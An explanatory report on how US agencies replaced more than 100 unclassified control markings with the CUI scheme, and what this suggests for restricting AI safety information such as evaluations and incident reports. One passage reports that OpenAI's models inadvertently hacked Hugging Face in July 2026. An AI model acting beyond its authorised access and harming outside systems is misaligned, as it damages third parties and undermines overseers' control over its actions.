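# What the US consolidation of unclassified control markings suggests for confidential AI safety information

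## Control markings, public-records law and AI safety information

A control marking is a label on a document that limits who may see it or how it may be stored. The best known is "Top Secret", but US agencies also mark a great deal of unclassified information. Before 2008 they used more than 100 different labels for this information. Since then, a single designation, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), has been replacing them.

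The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have a newer version of the same problem. They hold test results, accident records and descriptions of weaknesses. Some of this information would be dangerous if misused, and the public has good reason to want some of it. The companies restrict it under their own rules, and legislatures and regulators have added more rules.

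### Classified and unclassified information

"Classified" has a narrow meaning in US law. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels according to the harm that a leak could reasonably do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with specific authority may make the original decision, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight subject categories, among them military plans, cryptology and vulnerabilities of infrastructure that bear on national security. (The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear secrets separately.)

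The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. A private AI company's own test results would therefore not ordinarily qualify, even if they showed a serious danger.

Everything else is unclassified, but not necessarily public. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13556* (Federal Register, 2010), which created the CUI program, gives privacy, security, proprietary business interests and law enforcement investigations as examples of what agencies were protecting. The National Archives keeps the official list of categories, which includes records on battered spouses and children, consumer complaints, and the vulnerability of chemical plants to terrorism. The reasons for protecting this information are mostly clear. A witness whose address leaks may get hurt, even if the leak doesn't affect national security. A company that gives a regulator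 its formula expects the regulator not to pass it to a competitor.

CUI is limited in much the same way as classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) excludes from the category information that a private body keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or the body created or held it for one. So an evaluation report on an AI developer's server is normally neither classified nor CUI, though it may become CUI once the developer sends it to an agency.

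### Storing, sharing and releasing

Anyone responsible for restricted information has to decide how to store it, whom to share it with, and whether the public may have it. Officials call these decisions safeguarding, dissemination and public release, and people often treat them as one.

The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) operates more than 700 dams and, for emergency planning, maps the land that would flood if one failed. In a March bulletin, USACE (2008) told its staff to mark every copy of these maps "FOUO" ("For Official Use Only"), one of the older markings.

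That marking governed how the maps were stored, but not whether they could be shared. Nearby military bases could get copies on request but had to safeguard them as the marking required. Staff could also give copies to the emergency managers of downstream communities, and were to ask them not to distribute the maps to the public. The Corps made this a request rather than a requirement because it recognized that state law might oblige those managers to release their copies.

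Staff could display and discuss the whole map at a public meeting, but they needed written approval from headquarters to hand out copies of it. They could hand out the part that covered the locality. Someone who wrote in about a particular property could learn how deep the water would be there and when it would arrive.

The CUI regulation also separates these decisions. Dissemination means passing information to other authorized holders. Public release happens only when the agency that designated the information publishes it through its official process. Decontrol, the step between them, removes safeguarding and sharing limits, but under the Code of Federal Regulations it "does not constitute authorization for public release".

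### The Freedom of Information Act

Any person can force that last decision by requesting records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), part of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. The court considers the matter afresh, may read the records privately, and requires the agency to justify its refusal.

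FOIA has nine exemptions, four of which bear on AI safety information. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information protected by another statute, if that statute either leaves the agency no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding. Congress can therefore exempt a new kind of AI report from disclosure by passing such a statute, though any statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must expressly cite Exemption 3.

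Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from someone else. Under the test in an older guide, *FOIA Exemptions*, information is confidential if disclosure would probably hurt the supplier's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held instead that commercial information is confidential when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI developer can meet that test largely by routinely keeping the information private, as long as the agency also promises to do so.

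Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within and between agencies that a court would not order the agency to hand over in a lawsuit. It protects, among other things, advice and recommendations that officials give before a decision. An agency's internal debate about whether a model is safe would be a natural candidate for this protection.

These exemptions permit agencies to withhold information but do not require it (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Under the U.S. Code, an agency may withhold information only if a law prohibits disclosure or the agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects. The agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Officials must judge the content itself, because a control marking does not settle these questions.

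FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so a journalist cannot use it to request an evaluation report from an AI company. If the company sends the report to an agency, the journalist can request it from the agency, and Exemption 4 becomes one of the company's main defenses against disclosure.

### Too much restriction and too little

Over-restriction means withholding information, or limiting its circulation, when disclosure would do more good than harm. Under-protection means letting information get out, or reach too many people, when restricting it would do more good.

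The flood maps seem to have been over-restricted, and the best evidence is that the Corps changed its policy. According to DredgeWire's *USACE Publishes Policy Update for Inundation Maps* (2021), a repost of the Corps' own announcement, only emergency managers and other federal agencies previously had access, and they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement first. A new policy in October 2020 allowed the Corps to publish the maps in a national online database of dams. In *Full transparency*, Paul (2024) quotes Corps staff who use the maps in planning exercises with local emergency agencies and hope that people downstream will use them to make their own decisions.

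There was a real argument for restricting the information, since a map of who would drown could also help someone choose a target. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Key National Dam Database Gets Major Upgrade* answers that no terrorist attacked a US dam in the two decades after September 11, 2001, and adds that the restrictions helped conceal the failures of dam safety programs. The second point is harder to dismiss than the first, which is weak because successful secrecy would also result in no attacks.

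The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, under-protected its screening manual in 2009. That March, it posted the manual on a public contracting website while seeking bids to privatize screening at seven Montana airports. Staff had tried to black out the sensitive passages, but they applied the redactions improperly and the text remained readable. The manual stayed online until December.

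The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Breach of Sensitive Security Information* (2010) describes how this happened. The TSA had previously shared the manual through a password-protected site with bidders who signed non-disclosure agreements. Its lawyers and privacy officials objected to the way those agreements collected personal information, so the agency ran one solicitation without the manual. A bidder complained that competitors already had it from earlier rounds. The agency then stopped restricting access and released a redacted version to the public, but it mishandled the release.

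MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported a contrasting case in which the TSA used the same marking, Sensitive Security Information, to redact six pieces of information from an inspector general's audit, although earlier audits had already made them public. The inspector general, John Roth, accused the agency of "abusing its stewardship" of the marking. If he was right, this was over-marking, because officials applied the marking to information that did not meet the rule for it. The Corps staff who marked the flood maps, however, were following the policy of the day, which restricted too much. Better training might have prevented the TSA's redactions, but it would not have prevented the restrictions on the maps.

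### What AI safety information includes

"AI safety information" here means six kinds of material about frontier models. Developers hold most of it, though outside testers and governments have some.

| Kind | Who holds it | Who wants it | Harm that release could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation results: tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Developers, outside testers, government institutes | Regulators, customers, researchers, competitors | Points people with bad intentions to the most useful model |
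| Threat models: accounts of how a model could contribute to serious harm | Developers' safety teams, security agencies | Other developers, people who defend against cyber or biological attack | Can double as a plan |
| Known vulnerabilities: ways around a model's safeguards, or flaws that a model has found in other systems | The finder and the affected developer or owner | Everyone who has the same flaw | Attackers can act before anyone fixes it |
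| Safeguards: filters, monitoring, protection against theft of the model | Developers and their security contractors | Governments, auditors, competitors | Shows attackers what they have to evade |
| Incident reports: what went wrong, and how | Developers, victims, sometimes regulators | Victims, other developers, the public | Can reveal a method of attack or victims' private data |
| Risk assessments: judgments about whether a model is safe enough to train or release | Developers, and any regulator that receives them | Governments, investors, the public | Can expose weak points, future products and release dates |

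The right audience can differ within a single row. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that before training a new model, a company could state publicly whether its security protections meet its commitments, and give its home government the details. The public could then hold the company to that statement, which would reveal little to a thief.

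Secrecy can also stop being useful over time. A company might hide the location of the computing cluster where it trains a model because it fears a cyberattack. Belfield argues that these sites are becoming so large that their purpose will be increasingly obvious, and that satellite data can often show their power sources.

### Why developers withhold

A developer may keep a finding back because publication would endanger people, because it would help competitors, or because it would look bad.

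The first motive concerns information hazards, which are risks of harm from true information spreading. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, another leading AI developer. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company will publish its methods.

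Four months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, which is probably why they were treated differently. This suggests that information about an attack can stop being hazardous once no system in use is vulnerable to it. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027.

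Commercial secrecy protects the owner and can last as long as competitors lack the information. It can also be a convenient label. Companies have often described their training data as commercially sensitive, and having data that competitors lack is a real advantage. But Belfield also notes an allegation that openness about the data could reveal copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits. Outsiders cannot tell from the label "commercially sensitive" which of these concerns a company has.

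A company may also want to withhold information because it is embarrassing. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the following month that OpenAI had published a report conceding that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. A report like that can contain both technical details worth protecting and an admission the company would prefer to keep quiet. A company that withheld the whole report could truthfully cite the technical details as a reason.

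The White House order forbids US officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and the CUI regulation forbids marking information to hide negligence or ineptitude. Neither ban applies to a company deciding whether to publish its own findings. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary commitment that sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They promised to be open about how they manage risk, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Embarrassment is not among the exceptions, but each company judges for itself whether an exception applies.

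The US government had a patchwork of rules for its unclassified information, so it created a single scheme. Would a single scheme for AI safety information reduce over-restriction or make it worse?

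## The hundred-odd markings in use before 2008

According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the unclassified markings arose because agencies could not classify some documents but still wanted to warn their own staff that these were privileged or could do harm. Such material was collectively called Sensitive But Unclassified (SBU) and ranged from witness protection records to battery research.

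### How the markings multiplied

In 2004 Congress called for a program, the Information Sharing Environment, to help agencies exchange information about terrorism. The program's *Background on the Controlled Unclassified Information Framework* (2008) sorts the markings by origin. Some came from a statute, some from a regulation an agency issued after public comment, and some from an agency's internal directives. Sensitive Security Information, which the TSA used, had a basis in statute. For Official Use Only (FOUO), which the Corps of Engineers put on its flood maps, had no criteria in law, so the Defense Department used FOIA's exemptions as a guide for when to apply it.

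Internal directives were the easiest way to create a marking and apparently the most common. Carter Morris, an information-sharing official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), testified in 2007 that most markings came from internal policy and fewer from statute or regulation. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Over-Classification and Pseudo-Classification* (2009) prints three hearings on the subject, including his testimony.

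Agencies could adopt most markings without outside approval. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed them for *Information Sharing* (2006) and found that no government-wide policy covered most of the markings they used. The Department of Energy told GAO that it had tried to limit its markings but that some employees kept using unofficial ones. GAO lists 18 of these, including "In Confidence" and "Protected Battery Information".

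William Leonard directed the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification. He told the House subcommittee that people who created a new control tended to start from scratch and ignore existing ones. The attacks of September 11, 2001 gave agencies more reason to create controls. In March 2002 the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, asked agencies to review how they protected sensitive unclassified information. Agencies responded by tightening their controls, according to Meredith Fuchs, general counsel of the National Security Archive, a private research institute that makes heavy use of FOIA.

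### Where the figure of 107 comes from

Thomas McNamara (2007), program manager of the Information Sharing Environment, gave the best-known count in *Statement for the Record*. He told the House subcommittee in April 2007 that 20 departments and agencies had at least 107 markings and more than 131 processes for labeling or handling the information. In his spoken testimony, he added that these stemmed from about 280 statutory provisions and 150 regulations.

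A year earlier, GAO had asked 26 major agencies about their markings and counted only 56. Three agencies said they had none. GAO warned that its list might be incomplete because agencies had different ideas of what to report. Only one listed "Draft", for example, though others may well have used it. McNamara's staff found nearly twice as many markings at fewer agencies, probably because they counted more kinds of label.

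An interagency group, the Task Force on Controlled Unclassified Information (2009), later printed a list of 117 markings, which it described as partial. Some are near-duplicates, such as "SBU-NF" and "SBU/NOFORN", which both apparently mean that foreigners should not see the document. Others, such as "Attorney Client" and a copyright notice, would turn up in any large organization. The Task Force also wrote of "107 distinct SBU regimes", a phrase that overstates how separate many of them were. The figure is still a fair indication of scale, but the number of markings mattered more because they did not each have a single meaning.

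### The same label with different rules

At least 13 agencies used FOUO, and GAO found at least five definitions of it among them. Two agencies could send the same person documents with identical markings and expect different treatment for each.

Agencies also used Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES) in different ways. The Department of Commerce used it for information about protecting senior officials, while the Office of Personnel Management used it to protect investigators' sources and methods, evidence and pretrial reports. DHS used it without formally defining it. McNamara counted ten agencies with this marking, each of which decided for itself who could have access, so someone could read information at one agency and be refused the same information at another. Documents usually did not show which agency had marked them, so even a recipient who had every agency's rules could not tell which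 ones to follow.

Abbreviations also caused confusion. At the Environmental Protection Agency, "SSI" could mean either Sensitive Security Information or Source Selection Information, which concerns the choice of contractors.

Agencies also put different labels on the same information. GAO gives the example of a report on a drug-smuggling ring that was financing terrorism. Customs officers might mark it FOUO or LES and keep it in a locked cabinet or desk. The Drug Enforcement Administration might mark it "DEA Sensitive", which required stronger protection than SBU information normally got.

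Local police had the least chance of working all this out. The Task Force describes officials who received federal documents marked "sensitive" with no indication of how to store them or who else could see them. These officials were often reluctant to pass the information to other police or first responders who might have needed it. Morris described a similar case at a state fusion center, an office where federal, state and local analysts pool information about threats. The center received a report marked LES about a threat that police could have acted on. The staff did not know how widely they could share it, and when they called the agency that had sent it, they could not reach anyone who knew the rules, so they did not share it.

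The confusion also left some information under-protected. DHS told GAO that its state and local partners had occasionally posted SBU information on public websites. Eleven of the 26 agencies doubted that others would protect what they sent, and GAO noted that such doubts could lead agencies to share less. But nine agencies reported no difficulties sharing SBU information.

### How too little sharing became the problem to solve

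People had complained about these markings for decades, but the September 11 attacks made the complaints urgent. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to share information before the attacks, sometimes by accident and sometimes because they misunderstood the law. In the passage the Task Force quotes, the commission points to the divide between foreign and domestic agencies and does not mention unclassified markings.

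McNamara argued that information that helps to stop terrorists does not arrive labeled "terrorism information", and that some of it comes from unclassified sources. Cathy Lanier, then the police chief of Washington, D.C., gave the subcommittee an example. If a terrorist group was known to raise money by selling untaxed cigarettes, her patrol officers needed to know that so they could recognize such sales and report them. She wanted agencies to mark this kind of intelligence LES instead of classifying it, which would have let many more officers read it without making it public.

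By then, Congress had already passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which required the president to create the Information Sharing Environment to connect federal agencies with state, local and tribal governments and private companies. On December 16, 2005, President George W. Bush sent agencies a memorandum on how to build it. One of its guidelines called for standard procedures for sensitive but unclassified information across the federal government. Agencies had 90 days to list their existing procedures, identify the legal or policy authority for each one, and assess how well it worked. Officials were to draft recommendations first for information on terrorism, homeland security and law enforcement, and then for all other types.

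The work soon fell behind. The first program manager announced his resignation in January 2006. According to Fuchs, recommendations were due to reach the president that June, but McNamara's committee was still finishing them in April 2007.

Public access was a secondary concern in this history. The memorandum was meant mainly to get information to officials who could act on it, but Fuchs argued that the public needed information too. She cited the 9/11 Commission's finding that publicity about federal agents' arrest of al-Qaeda member Zacarias Moussaoui weeks before the attacks might have derailed the plot.

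Jane Harman, who chaired the subcommittee, gave a more recent example. DHS had written an unclassified survey of radicalization in California and marked it FOUO. Shortly before Harman was to hold a public hearing in California on that subject, her staff asked for permission to release the survey. DHS refused and could not provide a redacted version either. Harman already had the document, so better sharing between agencies would not have solved her problem.

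### Why agencies over-protected information

After a 90-day review, the Task Force recommended a single scheme for all SBU information. It found that agencies had inconsistent policies, that people were often unsure which policy applied, and that agencies applied even similar policies differently. It also found that many agencies lacked effective training, oversight and accountability, and it blamed this for "a tendency to over-protect information".

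GAO had found plenty of evidence that these controls were missing:

| Control | What agencies told GAO |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on who may apply a marking | 13 of 20 agencies had no limit for at least one of their markings |
| Specialized training for those who apply them | 12 of 23 had no policy for it |
| Periodic review of how well the practice works | 18 of 23 had no policy for it |
| Time limits | Only two agencies set them: five years at the Postal Service, ten at the Department of Agriculture |

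At NASA, about 20,000 civil servants and 80,000 contract employees could designate information as SBU. At most agencies, a marking stayed in force until something like a FOIA request prompted a review.

Some agencies were stricter about who could apply markings. At the Secret Service, only people with authority to classify information as Confidential could do so. Strictness could also vary within an agency. The Department of Energy used 18 unofficial labels, but it let only specially trained reviewers apply or remove its marking for controlled nuclear information.

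GAO's figures describe agencies' policies. GAO did not check a sample of documents to see how many deserved their markings. It concluded that weak controls made agencies more likely both to restrict information unnecessarily and to release information that needed protection. The Task Force went further and said that weak controls led to over-protection. That is plausible, because an employee with no training and no reviewer may well feel safer adding a marking than leaving it off, but neither body measured it.

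### What a common label could fix

A single label with one published definition would resolve much of the inconsistency. "SSI" would have one meaning instead of two. The Department of Transportation told GAO that it spent time working out whether other departments' protections matched its own, and it could stop doing that. The fusion center's staff could have looked up the rules for the threat report instead of trying to reach someone by phone.

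This would also prevent some over-restriction, because people who do not know the rules tend to withhold information. Leonard told the House Committee on Homeland Security that rules could be "empowering" because staff would know exactly what they could disclose and to whom.

But a common label would not help anyone judge whether a document needed protection. The classification system is the obvious comparison because it already had uniform levels, written guides and an oversight office. McNamara held it up as a success and a model for SBU information. A month earlier, Leonard had told the same subcommittee that his office had audited classification decisions and found that even trained classifiers with the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64 percent of the time". Some of the other decisions may have been doubtful rather than wrong, and the audit did not cover SBU information. Still,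 it suggests that people make many errors even with uniform rules and training.

Leonard thought incentives were the main reason. Officials knew they could lose their jobs or be prosecuted for disclosing too much. Staff with clearances were also supposed to challenge improper classification, but he knew of no one who had. Of the causes the Task Force listed, lack of accountability is therefore the hardest to fix with a common label. Someone would have to check for unnecessary markings, and there would have to be consequences for applying them.

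Standardization could also damage companies' trust in existing markings. Morris testified that DHS had three special markings, including Sensitive Security Information, that existed partly to persuade companies to give the government security information. He said that two of them were already working well and that companies trusted them, and he warned against losing that trust in the move to a common system. AI developers that voluntarily give test results to an agency are in a similar position, and they may care less about whether a label is standard than about whether it comes with protections they trust.

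The effect on the total amount of restricted information was harder to predict. Leonard expected a dependable marking for unclassified information to reduce over-classification, because some officials classified documents only for lack of another reliable way to protect them. But officials might use the same marking on documents they would otherwise have left unmarked. Nobody could reliably tell which effect would be larger, or even establish a baseline, because agencies did not track how many documents carried the existing markings.

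## How one category was designed, 2008 to 2016

McNamara's committee sent its recommendations to the White House in late 2007, according to the Information Sharing Environment's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Expanded Beyond the ISE*. The committee proposed a common framework for sensitive unclassified information and a new office at the National Archives to run it. President Bush adopted the plan in May 2008. Officials under President Obama redesigned it twice, in a 2010 executive order and a 2016 regulation. The three designs differ most in what entitles an agency to restrict information.

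### The 2008 memorandum

*Memorandum on Designation and Sharing of Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (Bush, 2008) made CUI the single name for most of what agencies had called "sensitive but unclassified" (SBU). It put the National Archives in charge and gave agencies five years to make the change.

The memorandum defined CUI broadly, as unclassified information that mattered to US national interests, or to the important interests of anyone outside the federal government, and that needed protection "under law or policy". An agency's own policy was enough, so agencies could keep using internal guidance to decide what to restrict, as long as they sent the guidance to the Archives for review. In that guidance, the head of an agency could designate information as CUI on grounds as loose as "business prudence".

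The handling rules, however, covered only terrorism-related information that federal agencies produced and shared through the Information Sharing Environment. An ordinary tax record could therefore meet the definition of CUI without being subject to the CUI rules.

Each document needed one decision about storage and another about sharing. Standard safeguarding meant baseline precautions, and enhanced safeguarding was for information whose disclosure would create "a risk of substantial harm". Under standard dissemination, people who held a document could pass it on if they reasonably believed that this would serve a lawful or official purpose. Under specified dissemination, they also had to follow instructions that came with the document. Bush allowed three of the four possible combinations:

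| Marking | Storage | Sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled with Standard Dissemination | Baseline precautions | At the holder's discretion, for a lawful or official purpose |
| Controlled with Specified Dissemination | Baseline precautions | As the attached instructions permit |
| Controlled Enhanced with Specified Dissemination | Stricter precautions | As the attached instructions permit |

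The missing combination would have let people share the most harmful information at their own discretion.

Agencies could not add their own markings, and senders could not impose extra requirements on a document's recipients. These rules would have helped the fusion center that could not find out how widely to share a threat report. If the report had carried the first marking in the table, the center's staff could have given it to any police officers who needed it for their work.

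Open-government advocates liked having fewer markings but doubted that the change would reduce secrecy. The Center for Effective Government's *White House Issues Memo on Controlled Unclassified Information* points out that Bush did not limit which officials could apply the markings or how long the markings lasted. Classified information normally loses its protection after 25 years, so an unclassified document could in theory stay restricted longer than a classified one.

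### The four exceptions

Bush excepted four existing sets of rules:

- Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, which companies voluntarily give to DHS
- Sensitive Security Information, which concerns transportation
- Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, which concerns chemical plants
- Safeguards Information, which concerns the security of nuclear plants and materials

He described them as infrastructure protection agreements that the new framework did not fully accommodate. Agencies were to use CUI markings for this information as far as they could, but the existing regulations still governed how they marked, stored and shared it.

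The Task Force on Controlled Unclassified Information later explained that these four were special because the government had negotiated each set of rules with the private sector through public rulemaking and had tailored it to one industry and one type of information. Companies did not want to lose the trust that had built up. Carter Morris of DHS had raised the same worry in Congress the year before the memorandum. The officials who ran the four programs suggested joining CUI only once it had proved reliable. The Task Force agreed and set a target of May 2016, which a program could ask to postpone if joining would cause serious harm.

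The Task Force also thought other information might deserve a temporary exception. It suggested two possible criteria: that much of the information came from outside the government on negotiated terms, or that people would supply it only if they trusted the protection. Test results that AI developers voluntarily give an agency could well meet both.

### What the 2009 Task Force proposed

Obama set up the Task Force in May 2009 and asked it, among other things, whether CUI should cover all SBU information. Eleven of its 12 member agencies said yes. They argued that a terrorism-only scheme would leave more than 100 markings in use elsewhere and force many agencies to run two systems. Staff would also have to separate terrorism-related information from the rest, and sometimes the connection to terrorism would become clear only later.

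The State Department disagreed. It wanted to keep CUI limited to terrorism-related information, so that anyone who saw the marking would know the document concerned terrorism. That signal would have been useful, but it was too late to preserve it, because DHS, the Defense Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies had already committed to using CUI for all their SBU information, whatever the Task Force decided.

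The Task Force made 40 recommendations. It wanted CUI to cover only information for which a statute, a regulation or an agency's policy created a "compelling requirement" for controls. New categories would go through four steps:

1. A senior official decides that there is a compelling requirement to protect a type of information that the agency routinely handles and that no existing category covers.
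2. The official sends a proposal to the National Archives, together with the statute, regulation or policy that supports it.
3. The Archives consults the CUI Council, a committee of agencies. It checks that the proposal clearly explains the justification and the handling rules, and that these are consistent with similar categories. It also makes sure that the agency understands any concern that the protection is excessive or would cost too much transparency.
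4. If the Archives approves the category, it publishes it in a public registry.

The Task Force called this process "designation". In the 2016 rule, that word refers to a later decision that a particular piece of information belongs in a category.

While the new system was being built, the president was to impose a moratorium on new SBU categories outside it. The moratorium would have bound only the executive branch, so Congress could still pass laws requiring agencies to protect new kinds of information.

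The Task Force also wanted controls to expire. Its members thought agencies had far too much CUI to review each document before lifting the controls, so they wanted each category to have its own end date or event, such as the end of a prosecution and any appeals. Without one, the controls would lapse ten years after someone identified the information as CUI. The Constitution Project, an advocacy group, had suggested two to ten years, and another group, OMB Watch, no more than five. The Task Force admitted that any period was "somewhat arbitrary" and chose ten years partly because a shorter one would mean more administrative work. Privacy law could still require some personal records to stay protected for a lifetime or longer.

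Another recommendation was for the Archives to start measuring SBU activity immediately, so that later assessments would have a baseline.

The Task Force thought that correctly deciding whether information was CUI mattered as much as protecting it afterwards. It recommended that agencies consider how well employees followed CUI policy when evaluating and promoting them, and that agencies be able to punish repeated violations. Of the 40 recommendations, these came closest to addressing the lopsided incentives Leonard had described.

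### The 2010 order required a legal basis

*EO 13556* (Obama, 2010) rescinded the 2008 memorandum and extended CUI to the whole executive branch. To count as CUI, information now needed a basis in a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, and an agency's internal policy was no longer enough. Agencies had 180 days to review every marking they used and send the Archives a list of proposed categories, with the legal basis for each.

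This was stricter than the Task Force's test in one way, because it ruled out the internal directives that had produced so many markings. But Obama did not adopt the words "compelling requirement". He also told the Archives that it could not reject any information that met the legal test, even if protecting it did more harm than good. The Archives could resolve conflicts between categories and choose their markings.

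An official can check whether a legal basis exists more easily than whether a need is compelling. But an outdated law still produces a valid category, even if it requires more secrecy than anyone now needs. New laws can also add categories. If Congress told an agency to keep AI developers' evaluation reports confidential, those reports would qualify as CUI once the agency held them, and the Archives would have to accept them as such.

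The order also provides that information should not be CUI if there is "significant doubt" about whether it should be. This provision is in a section about agencies' review of their old markings, so it is not obvious whether Obama also meant it for everyday decisions about single documents. The 2016 rule has a similar provision, but only for extra limits on sharing. Someone who still has significant doubt about such a limit after checking the agency's policy should leave it off. The rule has no such instruction for employees who are unsure whether a document is CUI at all, so they would have to look to the order.

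### The 2016 rule: CUI Basic and CUI Specified

It took almost six more years to turn the order into detailed regulations, which are in Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. ISOO's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) contains the final rule and the agency's replies to 245 public comments, which arrived in 29 submissions. The rule took effect on November 14, 2016.

It explains in more detail what counts as a legal basis. The law, regulation or government-wide policy must require agencies to control the information or specifically permit them to. A statute that says certain records are "exempt from" disclosure requirements can be enough, but an agency head's general authority to run the agency is not. Agencies also cannot cite FOIA as the basis. The Defense Department had used FOIA's exemptions to decide when to apply FOUO, so some of its FOUO documents would need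 a different legal basis or lose their protection.

One commenter worried that law enforcement agencies might lose the power to limit who saw their investigative files. ISOO confirmed that an agency could not restrict the circulation of that kind of information if no law, regulation or government-wide policy provided for controls on it.

Many laws require agencies to protect information but don't specify how. The rule calls this information CUI Basic and gives all of it the same default protection. Electronic systems must meet at least the "moderate" standard for confidentiality, the middle of three federal levels. CUI on paper needs at least one physical barrier when it is not under someone's direct control. Contractors with open-plan offices feared they would have to build new rooms, but ISOO replied that cubicle walls could be enough, provided employees closed the file or hid the screen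 when an unauthorized person came in.

Other laws specify how to protect the information, which is then called CUI Specified under the rule. Agencies follow the controls in the law and use the Basic rules for anything the law does not address.

The 2016 rule distinguishes CUI Specified from CUI Basic by how much detail the legislators or officials who wrote the controls included, whereas the 2008 design based enhanced safeguarding on how much harm a disclosure could do. CUI Specified is therefore not necessarily more sensitive than CUI Basic, and its controls may be different without being stricter. Basing the distinction on detail made it possible to bring in the four excepted programs without rewriting their regulations, and all four are now categories of CUI Specified.

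The rule also went further on computer security than the Task Force had recommended. The Task Force had pointed out that CUI was not created to improve computer security. It wanted agencies to start with training, marking and oversight, which it thought would achieve most of the benefits at a fraction of the cost, and to phase in technical requirements later. ISOO included the technical standards from the start and told agencies to write a version of them into agreements with outside organizations. Universities and research bodies objected to the expense. ISOO answered that the government still had a duty to protect information after sharing it.

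### Sharing, challenges and decontrol

CUI began as a way to get information to people who could use it, but the final rule only recommends that agencies share it. The proposed rule had made sharing the default wherever it served a lawful government purpose. ISOO weakened this requirement after agencies objected. It acknowledged that agencies might continue to keep some information to themselves, but thought a general duty to share would conflict with their legal powers and responsibilities.

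Agencies can limit sharing only with controls from a list that the Archives approves, and only the agency that designated the information can apply them. Some commenters wanted further checks on over-marking, but ISOO and its advisory council considered the kind of review procedures these commenters suggested too burdensome or inconsistent with the program's goals. ISOO expected the fixed list of categories, the uniform rules and the right to challenge a marking to prevent much of the over-marking.

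Anyone authorized to hold CUI can make such a challenge, whether or not they work for the government. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, say when it expects to answer, give contact details for the official who will decide, and let the challenger explain the objection. Challengers can remain anonymous, and the agency may not retaliate against them. If they disagree with the result, they can take the dispute to ISOO. They must keep treating the information as CUI until the challenge is resolved.

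These protections might lead to the challenges that Leonard had found missing from the classification system. But a challenger must already be authorized to have the document, so a journalist who suspects an agency is over-marking its reports cannot use this process.

The rule also classes over-marking, like careless disclosure, as "misuse" of CUI, so in principle employees can be punished for restricting too much. But ISOO (2026), in September guidance to agencies, explains that sanctions come from the laws behind each category and from an agency's existing disciplinary powers. An employee who wrongly adds a marking may therefore face no specific penalty. Omitting a marking gives an employee little protection, because the handling rules still apply to unmarked information that qualifies as CUI.

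The ten-year limit disappeared. Agencies should lift controls "as soon as practicable" and, under the rule, need to give an end date or event only "where feasible". ISOO explained that some agencies might not have the resources to regularly review their vast amounts of stored information. This is a good reason not to require regular reviews, but a weaker reason to drop the time limit. The Task Force had proposed automatic expiry because agencies could not review everything.

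ISOO partly reversed this choice in its 2026 guidance by telling agencies to identify a specific date or event for lifting controls on all CUI, without the qualifier "where feasible". It set no maximum period, so an agency could still choose a date decades away.

The main safeguards that the Task Force proposed fared as follows:

| Task Force proposal | What happened to it in the order and the rule |
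| --- | --- |
| One scheme for all SBU information | Kept |
| A "compelling requirement" for controls | Replaced by a legal basis, which an agency's own policy cannot provide |
| Central review of new categories | Partly kept: the Archives approves categories but cannot reject information that meets the legal test |
| Moratorium on new categories outside CUI | Replaced by a permanent ban on markings outside CUI |
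| Controls lapse after ten years by default | Dropped |
| Training before anyone may identify CUI | Partly kept: employees must have training when they start and every two years, but the rule does not make it a condition for applying markings |
| Challenges, with appeals to the CUI Council | Kept, but appeals go to ISOO; the rule adds anonymity and a ban on retaliation |
| Performance under CUI policy counts in evaluations and promotions | Dropped |
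| Sanctions for repeated violations | Partly kept: agencies can use the disciplinary powers they already have |
| Baseline measurement of the old system | Dropped |
| Annual public report on progress | Partly kept: annual for five years, then every two years |

The measures that make agencies' rules consistent survived best. Those meant to reduce the amount of restricted information did less well, although the requirement for a legal basis could reduce it considerably if agencies applied it strictly. Without a baseline, the effect would be difficult to measure.

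### One label over many categories

The CUI Registry is the public list of the categories of information that agencies may mark as CUI, with the legal basis for each. The Center for Effective Government's *Administration Identifies Unclassified Information to be Safeguarded* reports that the Archives released the first version on November 4, 2011, exactly a year after the order. One commenter on the 2016 rule feared that a public list would help people who wanted to obtain the information. ISOO replied that the Registry mostly pointed to laws and standards that anyone could already read.

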